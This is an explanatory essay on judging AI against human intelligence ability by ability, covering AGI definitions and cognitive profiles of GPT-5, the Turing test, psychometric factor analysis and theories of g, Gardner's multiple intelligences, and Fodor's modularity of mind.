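# Judging AI against human intelligence ability by ability

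## What is claimed when AI is judged ability by ability

Ability-by-ability assessment compares artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence. An evaluator lists human mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, tests an AI system on each, and judges from the results how close the system comes to human general intelligence. General intelligence here means the capacity to cope with a wide range of problems, including new ones, though whether it is a single capacity is disputed. Psychologists have long tested people ability by ability, and AI researchers have recently adapted psychologists' lists of abilities to machines.

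*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) grades GPT-5, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own) from the company OpenAI, on ten abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in calculus, where one sample problem is to find the value of $k$ for which the integral $\int_0^\infty kxe^{-2x}\,dx$ equals 1 (the answer is 4). It got no marks for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The sample questions for that ability are about the name of a woman the system met yesterday and the topic of yesterday's conversation.

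Most adults could not solve the integral, but nearly all of them could tell you what they talked about yesterday. It is hard to tell from these two facts whether GPT-5 is more or less intelligent than a person, and they bear on different parts of what people mean by intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) observes that nearly all definitions of intelligence stress either skill at particular tasks or generality and adaptation, and often only one of the two. The natural next step is to list what else the system can and cannot do, until nothing important remains.

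### Tasks, tests and abilities

A task is a single piece of work that can go well or badly, such as solving an integral. A test is a set of tasks that an examiner gives under fixed conditions and scores by fixed rules, like a school calculus exam. An ability is a lasting capacity to do well on a whole class of tasks. Examiners can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from results. An examiner who sees ten solved integrals infers that the student could solve an eleventh, but if the student copied the answers, the inference fails even though the score is perfect. The same problem arises with AI when companies train a model on material very close to the test, as they sometimes do, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword the questions.

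A benchmark is a test that researchers use to compare AI systems, such as the ImageNet challenge, in which programs compete at labelling photographs. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) objected in *The limits of machine intelligence* that most such benchmarks measure performance on narrow tasks and give no indication of general intelligence. The program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Ke Jie but could not apply any of that skill to another problem.

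Such programs lack general intelligence, the defining property of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The level required is usually human level, but definitions otherwise differ. Shevlin and colleagues define AGI as AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can solve. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition by tasks is more intuitive, but nobody could check it by going through the tasks, because there is no end to them. If people rely on a small number of abilities to do these tasks, an evaluator can test the abilities without testing most of the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, hypothesizes that a system with a serious weakness in any of the proposal's ten "faculties" will probably fail at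 some real-world tasks that most people can do.

Such testing produces a cognitive profile, which lists a system's scores on each ability without adding them up. GPT-5's 2025 profile, for example, includes scores of 10 out of 10 for mathematics, 4 for visual processing and 0 for long-term memory storage. Researchers call such uneven profiles "jagged". Later models may well have profiles with a different shape.

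### Judging the whole at once

An older proposal does not use a list of abilities. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with a less vague one, based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the standard Turing test today, the hidden players are a machine and a person, both claim to be the person, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart.

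The questions may touch on almost anything. Turing's own examples include a chess position, a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines because he never could write poetry, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player takes about 30 seconds to answer 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. That answer would lose a mark on an arithmetic test, but it may well help in the imitation game, since people make the same kind of slip. Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

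The interrogator in Turing's imitation game forms one judgement of the whole exchange, weighing the answers however he likes, rather than scoring poetry, chess and sums separately. Passing counts in a machine's favour, but Turing did not claim that a machine that fails cannot think. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well.

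A single overall judgement of an AI can rest on much besides its intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. When they instructed OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and has no great knowledge of the world, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36%. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that the witness lacked knowledge an AI would have had. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence, which seems right on their evidence.

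Results also depend on the test conditions. When Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the model for a person. The model was the older GPT-4, however, so the extra time may not fully explain the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish in which 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided. This is no better than guessing, though 36 games is a small sample.

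General intelligence can be judged as a whole without a Turing test. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of their conversation and problem-solving, and that we should judge machines the same way. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their rule: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the comment as dividing the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues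 find that the leading language models already meet the two lower tiers, and conclude that AGI exists.

The year before, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 57% of the marks needed for AGI. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, but much of it comes from method. Both sides care about breadth; Chen and colleagues say a pocket calculator is not generally intelligent, however fast it calculates. But they let evidence accumulate, so a system with enough successes can qualify despite a few gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve a tenth of the total for long-term memory storage, and a system cannot make up those points with successes elsewhere, such as olympiad medals.

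### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case for judging AI by a list of abilities looks like this:

1. Human general intelligence divides into abilities that researchers can list.
2. Researchers can test each ability separately, and the test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.
3. The results on the separate abilities settle how the system stands as a whole.
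4. The list leaves out nothing essential to general intelligence.

If all four hold, a system that reaches human level on every item has human-level general intelligence. The wording is a reconstruction, but Hendrycks and colleagues come close to stating each step, and the places where they hesitate are informative.

Those who judge AI ability by ability write that human cognition is "not a monolithic capability" but a structure of many distinct abilities. The evidence is statistical. Psychologists find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They also find a general factor, *g*, common to all the tests, which suggests that the abilities are not wholly separate.

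On measurement, they propose to give machines "the gauntlet of cognitive batteries used to test people". The opening case is hard to score on such tests. If a user pastes yesterday's conversation into today's, a model will answer questions about it, but it is unclear whether that counts as remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a long stretch of pasted text as a workaround that hides the missing ability. Burnell and colleagues want to measure what a system accomplishes, however it does so, and to include any built-in tools, so they would presumably credit a system with memory if it automatically filed and looked up old conversations. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an extreme version of the problem. He argues that a large enough table of stored replies could handle any typed exchange, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He is criticizing the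 Turing test, but a table could also hold the answers to a test of one ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues make their boldest claim when they combine the abilities into a single score. They weight the ten abilities equally and add them up, and they say a total of 100% "signifies AGI". They also warn that the total could mislead, since a system might score 90% with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. This problem disappears at 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. But a system might pass every test separately and still be poor at using its abilities together. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition in their list as composites of the other eight faculties.

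Hendrycks and colleagues say that their conception of intelligence is "not exhaustive". It leaves out bodily skill, for instance. Chen and colleagues would not count that as essential, since they argue that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, replies that Chen and colleagues started from a definition of AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world.

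People can draw two conclusions from judging AI this way. The stronger is the one just stated, that a full score *is* general intelligence, and it needs every premise. The weaker is that a cognitive profile is useful for diagnosis. From GPT-5's zero for memory storage, engineers learn what to repair, and users learn not to count on the model to recall last week's instructions. Diagnosis requires tests that measure something stable enough to predict failures, but nobody has to add up the scores, and the list of abilities may be incomplete. Burnell and colleagues mostly limit themselves to the weaker conclusion. They present the profile as a way to understand strengths and weaknesses, and they say that "further scrutiny would be required" even for a system that beat 99% of people on all ten faculties, because no human sample is likely to capture the full range of what people can do.

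A claim between these two uses the method negatively, to show that a system lacks general intelligence. It is easier to defend than the strong conclusion. If an ability is essential to general intelligence, a system that scores zero on it falls short, even if the list of abilities is incomplete. Only a favourable verdict requires a complete list. The argument then depends on whether the ability is essential. David Duffy, also commenting at Daily Nous, compares the forgetfulness of language models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a human memory disorder, and doubts that people with such a deficit lose their general intelligence. If he is right about people, GPT-5's zero for memory is a serious fault but does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence.

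There are two broader objections to the method. The first is that a list of abilities leaves out what unifies intelligence. Shevlin and colleagues, who do not oppose profiles as such, define general intelligence as the ability to bring "the same core suite of cognitive resources" to many different tasks, and a machine could pass every test on a list by using a separate device for each. The second, opposite objection is that the abilities do not add up to a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that for any formula that turns scores on many kinds of task into one figure, an equally plausible formula would give a very different figure. A defender of the method cannot answer both objections with the same change. Adding a test of how well a system combines its abilities would partly satisfy Shevlin and colleagues, but for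 Chilson and Schwitzgebel it would be one more score with no right weight.

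## How human intelligence came to be divided into abilities

The lists of abilities that AI researchers adapted from psychology rest on more than a century of mental testing. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. For example, someone with a large vocabulary will probably do better than average at arithmetic, and better still at understanding a difficult passage. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts this pattern among the most replicated findings in psychology.

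Psychologists have used one statistical method, factor analysis, to argue both for a single general intelligence and for several distinct abilities.

### Factor analysis with four tests

Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, remembering a list of words, and matching shapes. For each pair of tests she calculates the correlation, a number that is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. She gets these results:

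| | Arithmetic | Word list | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Word list | | | 0.30 |

She now asks whether a single unobserved variable, a factor, could produce all six numbers. She puts the scores on a common scale and assumes that a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = \lambda_i f + u_i$$

Here $f$ is the person's standing on the factor, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and $u_i$ is everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. If the $u$'s are uncorrelated with $f$ and with one another, two tests correlate only because of the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

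The psychologist can't see the loadings, but she can calculate them from the correlations. She multiplies vocabulary's correlation with arithmetic by its correlation with the word list, then divides by the correlation between arithmetic and the word list. The result, $0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$, is the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for the word list and 0.5 for shapes. These four loadings have to reproduce all six correlations, which could easily have failed, but here they do. For example, $0.8 \times 0.5$ gives the correlation of 0.40 between vocabulary and shapes, and $0.6 \times 0.5$ gives the correlation of 0.30 between the word list and shapes.

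The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in people's scores that the factor accounts for. It is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for shapes, and the average over the four tests is 43.5%. In real sets of tests, *g* usually accounts for about 40 to 50%.

Real correlations never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best. If the word list and the shapes had correlated at 0.45, a single factor with these loadings would leave 0.15 of that correlation unexplained, and the psychologist might add a second factor for whatever those two tests share. Factors like this, shared by some tests but not all, are the statistical basis for dividing intelligence into abilities.

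### From one factor to three layers

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea of a common factor in 1904 and later called it *g*. He thought of it as a capacity to see relations between things and draw new conclusions from them. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he attributed differences in *g* to differences in a kind of "mental energy". In his original scheme, each test measured only *g* and a skill specific to that test.

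L. L. Thurstone, an American, looked for several factors instead of one. In 1938 he published a list of primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial visualisation, with no *g* above them. He and Spearman reached such different conclusions partly because they used different tests, and partly because the same correlations can fit more than one set of factors.

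The same test correlations can be explained by general intelligence or by two nearly separate abilities. Suppose that, among two verbal and two spatial tests, tests of the same kind correlate at 0.52 and tests of different kinds at 0.20. One analyst explains this by a general factor on which every test loads 0.6, plus a second factor on which the verbal tests load 0.4 and the spatial tests −0.4. With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings, which gives $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$ for tests of the same kind and $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$ for the others. Another analyst proposes a verbal factor, on which the verbal tests load about 0.71 and the spatial tests 0.14, and a spatial factor with these loadings reversed. This also gives correlations of 0.52 and 0.20.

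Thurstone preferred the solution in which each test loads on as few factors as possible. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but the correlations don't require it. He also later let the factors correlate with one another. In the example, each test could load 0.72 on its own factor and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.38 between the two factors. When several factors correlate, an analyst can factor-analyse them too, and *g* reappears as a higher-level factor.

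Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn divided intelligence into two broad abilities, fluid and crystallized. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a row of shapes. Crystallized intelligence is knowledge and skill that people acquire from their culture, such as vocabulary. Fluid intelligence tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up well into old age, which is a reason to separate the two that doesn't depend on factor analysis. Cattell and Horn later added other broad abilities, including memory and speed.

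John Carroll then reexamined the existing evidence in a 1993 book. According to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, his data sets dated from 1925 to 1987 and came from a mostly Western list of countries that included the United States, Japan, Argentina and Saudi Arabia. Carroll arranged the results in three layers, or strata. The bottom layer has over 70 narrow abilities, the middle has eight broad ones, and the top has *g*, according to *Giftedness*, a review of research on gifted people. Induction, for example, is a narrow ability within the broad ability of fluid reasoning.

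The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, merges Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, likens the merger to an arranged marriage, which the test author Richard Woodcock brokered in 1999 because two new intelligence tests needed a common vocabulary. Horn and Carroll both came to dislike the label, and the three theorists disagreed about *g*. Horn regarded it as a statistical abstraction, not an ability. Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. Carroll defended *g*, but wrote that it remained an open question whether it was "merely a mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

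These theories share the middle layer, which matters most to anyone who wants a list of abilities. The number of abilities in that layer is unsettled. *Giftedness* reports a later version with 16 broad abilities, twice as many as Carroll listed.

### How well the broad abilities hold up

Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom challenged CHC theory in 2019. Their dispute with its defenders is mostly about whether psychologists should interpret a person's scores on the broad abilities or only the overall score. McGrew and colleagues summarise the research of Canivez and his collaborators as finding that *g* is measurable and predicts a good deal, whereas the broad scores are too unreliable for individuals and add very little once *g* is accounted for. If so, a child's profile of broad scores largely reflects the overall score, with some noise.

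McGrew and colleagues reply that this result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Canivez's group uses a bifactor model, in which every test loads directly on *g* and the broad abilities account for variation that *g* does not explain. Timothy Keith, Matthew Reynolds and their collaborators use hierarchical models, in which *g* acts largely through the broad abilities. In these models, some broad abilities help explain achievement in reading, writing or mathematics even when *g* is included. McGrew and colleagues also analysed a recent test battery by mapping the direct links between tests, without a general factor, and recovered the main broad abilities.

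McGrew's own reanalysis of 46 tests partly supports both sides. He and Carroll began it in May 2003, about a month before Carroll died, and McGrew completed it in 2022 with a bifactor model of data from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. He found a large *g*, on which 35 of the 46 tests loaded at least 0.50, and ten other factors. How much the broad abilities add beyond *g* depends heavily on the test. Separately from *g*, crystallized intelligence accounted for 42% of the differences in scores on a test of naming pictures (a loading of 0.65), but only 2% on a test of understanding spoken passages (a loading of 0.14).

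Critics also accuse CHC of circularity, because the Woodcock-Johnson tests were designed around the theory and researchers then cited data from those tests as evidence for it. McGrew accepts that the charge had some merit in the early years but considers it moot now. His 46 tests don't rebut it, because they all come from the third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson. *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020) offers a better answer. It combined six intelligence tests and data from nearly 4,000 people aged 6 to 18, and McGrew reports that 65 of the 66 subtests fell under the broad ability to which CHC assigns them. This is good evidence that the groupings aren't peculiar to one test, but it isn't fully independent of the theory. By McGrew's own account, CHC guided the design of most major intelligence tests, and psychologists who set out to write a test of fluid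 reasoning will tend to write similar tasks.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

While Canivez wants to give *g* more weight than CHC does, the American psychologist Howard Gardner wanted to end *g*'s dominance. In 1983 he proposed that people have several independent intelligences, and his list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic (skill at recognising and classifying living things). The theory is very popular with teachers. Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, cites a survey in which 90% of American trainee teachers planned to use it.

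The claim that the intelligences are independent can be tested. If it is true, how good someone is with language should not predict how good they are with space or numbers. Gardner, writing with Joseph Walters, accepted that significant correlations on suitable tests would invalidate the claim.

In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences, along with a separate test of general ability. The tests mostly correlated positively, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. One of the highest-loading tests was a classification task from the naturalistic domain, which has no obvious connection with schoolwork. All the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability. The musical and bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not, so Gardner may have been right that some talents lie largely outside *g*. Traditional psychologists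 would hesitate to call these talents intelligence.

Gardner objected that the tests all relied on language and logic, whatever they were supposed to measure, so they were bound to correlate. But Visser had used nonverbal tests for most of the domains. In a published reply, which Waterhouse reports, Visser and colleagues added that correlations depend on how people's performances differ, not on whether a question contains words. So the wording of a test can make scores correlate only if some people in the study struggle to understand it.

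Other studies are less clear-cut. A factor analysis that Waterhouse cites found separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales. Another study gave 294 children a set of Gardner-style tasks and a set of conventional ability tests, and found one factor for each set but no general factor across the two. This gives some support to Gardner's view that ordinary tests miss something, but the single factor shared by the Gardner-style tasks is hard to reconcile with his claim that the intelligences are independent. Gardner also declined to develop standard tests of his intelligences, so researchers have had to devise their own, and a defender can always object that they measured the wrong thing. The evidence against full independence is nevertheless strong, at least for language, reasoning and space. Gardner also claimed that each intelligence has its own machinery in the brain, but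 that is a separate question about mental modules.

### Why the tests correlate

Few researchers doubt that *g* exists as a statistical factor, but they disagree about what produces it. Spearman proposed that people differ in some single property of the mind or brain, and that all test scores rise and fall with this property because every test draws on it. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this kind of factor to temperature. If you take readings from several thermometers in different places, the readings correlate because temperature causes all of them. An economic index, by contrast, summarizes how an economy is doing but doesn't cause the sales and wages from which economists calculate it.

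If *g* is like temperature, researchers should be able to say what it is. Spearman suggested mental energy, and later researchers suggested mental speed and working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds). Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has brought no consensus. The lack of consensus makes the alternatives worth taking seriously, but it doesn't refute a single cause, since people could measure temperature long before they understood it.

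**Many small elements.** The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear where there is no general ability. In his model, a mind can contain many small elements, say 10,000, such as bits of knowledge or simple mental operations. Each person has only some of them, and having one element makes a person no more likely to have another. Each of the four tests above draws on a random selection of elements, and a person's score is the number of those elements the person has.

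Let vocabulary draw on 6,400 elements and arithmetic on 4,900. Since the selections are random, about 64% of arithmetic's elements will also be among vocabulary's, which makes 3,136 in common. The correlation between two such tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

$$r = \frac{3136}{\sqrt{6400 \times 4900}} = \frac{3136}{5600} = 0.56$$

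This is exactly the correlation in the table. If the word list draws on 3,600 elements and shapes on 2,500, they share about 900, and their correlation is $900/3000 = 0.30$. The other four correlations also match the table. A psychologist who analysed these scores would find a single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, though no element is more general than any other. Twenty such tests, five of each size, would almost certainly have no element common to all of them.

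The factor would track how many elements a person has, and someone might call having many of them a general ability. But that number is a total, like the economic index, and nothing in the person's mind corresponds to it apart from the elements themselves.

Van der Maas and colleagues list several objections to Thomson from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although one would expect a narrow test to draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks look almost the same. Brain damage can remove one specific skill and leave the rest intact, which is odd if every skill is made up of elements shared with other skills. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the evidence for these objections is.

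**Overlapping processes.** In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a revision of Thomson's idea, called process overlap theory, that addresses some of these difficulties. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the theory as holding that a test question usually requires several mental processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as language or space, and others are general, chiefly the processes that control attention. No single process is necessary for every question. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, the main change from Thomson is that tests use the general processes much more often than the specific ones, rather than drawing on all of them equally. Two verbal tests share more processes than a verbal test and a spatial one do, so the theory accounts for broad abilities as well as for *g*.

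Unlike Thomson's simple addition of elements, process overlap theory limits how far a strength in one process can make up for a weakness in another. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a person who is weak in one verbal process may get by with other verbal processes, but other general processes can't make up for a weakness in a general one. Poor control of attention would then lower scores on many different tests.

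**Mutual reinforcement.** Thomson, Kovacs and Conway all explain the correlations by what the tests have in common. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the abilities are separate to begin with and help one another to grow. A child with good language learns to reason more easily, and reasoning in turn helps the child to learn language. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence. The growth of ability $i$, whose level is $x_i$, follows the equation

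$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

The first part is growth that slows as the ability nears its own limit $K_i$, which depends on genes and environment. The second part is the help it gets from the other abilities, with $M_{ij}$ as the strength of the help from ability $j$. Growth stops when the two parts cancel out, which happens when

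$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each ability thus ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. For example, two children might both have a limit of 6 for reasoning, but limits of 18 and 6 for language. If each ability adds 0.2 times its level to the other, the first child ends up at 20 for language and 10 for reasoning, while the second ends up at 7.5 for both. The first child reasons better only because of better language. If the two limits vary equally and independently across a large group of children, these contributions alone produce a correlation of nearly 0.4 between the abilities.

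Gilles Gignac objected that mutual reinforcement should make correlations weak in young children and stronger later, whereas *g* is stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal. The model can produce positive correlations overall even if the reinforcement is weak and patchy and some abilities hinder others. This counts in its favour because it fits the common finding that training in one skill does little for unrelated ones.

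More factor analysis of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a model in which all abilities reinforce each other equally implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. They think all these mechanisms may play some part. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as data on how abilities develop in individual children or on what happens to the other abilities when one improves.

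### Differences between people and the parts of a mind

Thomson's model shows that there can be one factor without one corresponding part of the mind. Conversely, a capacity that everybody has to the same degree produces no factor, however important it is, because factor analysis starts from correlations, which depend only on differences between people.

Suppose a psychologist adds a fifth test, in which adults hear sentences like "the cup is on the table" and point to the matching picture. Everyone gets full marks. Because the scores don't vary, they can't be correlated with scores on the other tests, so the psychologist leaves the test out of the analysis. Yet understanding simple sentences is a remarkable capacity, and people need it to follow the instructions for nearly every other test.

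Factors can also appear or disappear depending on who takes the tests. If a hundred people with good eyesight take a set of printed and spoken tests, eyesight will contribute nothing to the correlations between their scores. If ten blind people join the group and take the same tests, they will fail every printed test and do as well as anyone on the spoken ones. Their scores will produce a strong factor for printed tests, even though nothing has changed in the minds of the original hundred.

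This matters for AI because a machine may lack a capacity that all people have. A list of abilities from factor analysis would omit it, since psychologists had no reason to measure it as a difference between people. Including such capacities requires other methods, such as studying how people perform tasks or what they lose through brain damage.

Van der Maas and colleagues trace the confusion to a long-standing division between psychologists who study how the mind works and those who study how people differ. A psychologist could know exactly how people do arithmetic without knowing why some do it better than others. The amount of practice explains much of the difference between chess players, but almost nothing about how a player chooses a move. So a single general factor in the scores does not imply that the brain has a single module for general intelligence.

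In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested whether the pattern of abilities found between people also appears within individuals. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks of speed, memory for lists and working memory on about a hundred days each, over roughly six months. They could then calculate for each person whether a good day on one task was also a good day on the others. These correlations did not match those between people, as they should have if the structure of differences between people were also the structure of each mind. They also varied considerably from person to person, and *g* was much less prominent within individuals than between them, although working memory contributed the largest share of common variance in both cases.

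The result is a strong reason not to read a factor as a mechanism in each person. It doesn't supply the missing list of parts, though, because daily ups and downs reflect things like motivation, and a part of the mind that works equally well every day would again not show up in them. With practice, the speed tasks may also have stopped measuring quite the same ability, since their correlation with a paper-and-pencil measure of speed fell from 0.58 at the start to 0.28 by the end. Schmiedek and colleagues checked for this by including the later scores in their comparison.

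McGrew reports that Carroll, who did more factor analysis than almost anyone, found the method most useful for identifying differences between tests. When two tests fell on different factors, he took this as a sign that they probably involve different processes, or at least depend on different kinds of material. He was much slower to conclude that tests on the same factor involve the same processes. On his view, the broad abilities of CHC are a good reason to test vocabulary and spatial reasoning separately in people, but they are weak evidence that either ability is a single process.

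## Whether separate abilities mean separate mechanisms

Carroll's caution leaves open whether each ability on psychologists' lists has its own mechanism. The answer affects how much an evaluator can learn by testing one ability at a time. If the mind has a separate part for reasoning, a reasoning test shows how well that part works in any task that uses it. If reasoning draws on the whole mind, the same test may be a poor guide to how well someone reasons when a task also involves memory, language and other people.

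### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of such parts in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He called them modules and listed nine features they tend to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes each one. A system counts as a module if it has most of the nine features to a fair degree.

Two of the features matter most here. A module is domain-specific, meaning it deals with one kind of input, such as faces or spoken sentences. It is also informationally encapsulated, meaning that while it works it can use only its input and its own store of information, not anything else the person knows. Fodor regarded encapsulation as close to essential, and it helps to explain several of the other features. A system that uses little information can work fast. Because it has no access to the person's wishes, it also runs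 whether or not they want it to. English speakers, for example, can't choose to hear spoken English as mere noise.

The standard test case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in short fins. The fins fold back like arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other, and the line with the spreading fins looks longer. Someone who measures both lines learns that they are equal, but one still looks longer. If vision drew on everything the viewer knows, the illusion would disappear after measuring. On Fodor's account, it persists because the visual system has no access to the new belief.

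The illusion fits the definition less well than it seems to. Researchers in the 1960s found that susceptibility varies with culture and age, and that adults in some hunter-gatherer groups of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. This suggests that experience while growing up shapes this part of vision, which counts against the idea that it is simply innate, though it doesn't show that adults can change what they see by learning a fact. Other illusions fit the definition even less well. People who see one flash of light while hearing two beeps report two flashes, so hearing affects vision, and it is hard to think of a single specialised system that would cover both. Encapsulation is probably a matter of degree, even in perception.

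### Why Fodor thought general thinking is different

Fodor applied his definition of a module only to perception and language. He argued that the central systems, which determine what a person believes and decides, are not modules, because forming a belief has two properties that rule out encapsulation.

The first is that any belief may bear on any other, a property Fodor called isotropy. Suppose a woman wonders why her neighbour's post is piling up. A remark he once made about a sick aunt, a news report of an airport strike, or his recent change of job might matter. Nobody could have listed the relevant facts in advance. A system that could consult only a private store of information about post and neighbours would miss most of them.

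The other property, which he named "Quinean" after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that how well a belief is supported depends on all of a person's beliefs as a whole. The woman may prefer the airport strike to a burglary as an explanation because it is simpler and requires her to change less of what she already believes. She can judge that only by considering all her beliefs together.

Fodor took both properties from the way scientists test theories, but his argument doesn't need everyday thought to be as wide-ranging as science. This answers the objection that one person deciding what to think about a pile of post is not much like a scientific community working for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it is hard to see central thinking as anything but relatively global, and that this is enough for the argument.

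Fodor doubted that psychology could explain general thinking. A successful science, he wrote, needs simple subsystems that "behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ", a condition that modules meet but general thinking doesn't.

The same worry applies to tests of reasoning. A typical test question supplies every fact the examinee needs and few that she doesn't, so it measures how well she draws conclusions from given premises. The woman with the absent neighbour instead had to work out which of the thousands of things she knew were relevant. A person or a machine could do very well at the first task and badly at the second. An evaluator can make the test more realistic by burying the relevant facts in a long case file, or by leaving the examinee to supply them from memory, but a low score might then come from weak reasoning, patchy knowledge or poor memory.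 Reasoning is still testable if Fodor's argument is right, but the purest tests of it leave out much of what reasoning involves.

### Minds made entirely of modules

Other theorists hold that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason and plan. This view is called massive modularity, and its best-known defenders include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

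Cosmides and Tooby argued that natural selection should have favoured a mind with many specialised tools, like a Swiss Army knife. Our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, and Cosmides and Tooby claimed that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than a general one. That claim is the weak point of the argument. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. People who know the rules of chess, tax law and cricket have a lot of specialised knowledge, but nobody infers that they have a separate mental device for each.

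Carruthers also argued that natural selection can improve one part of an organism only if that part can change without upsetting the rest, so a mind as complex as ours must consist of parts that can change separately. Critics reply that many biological traits don't change separately. The number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body's two sides match, and the sizes of different brain areas tend to evolve together.

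He also argued that because a mind has to finish its computations in a reasonable time, each process must have access to only part of what the person knows. This doesn't follow. A process could have access to all of that knowledge and still finish quickly by searching only a little of it, just as a reader with access to a whole library can find an answer by opening three books.

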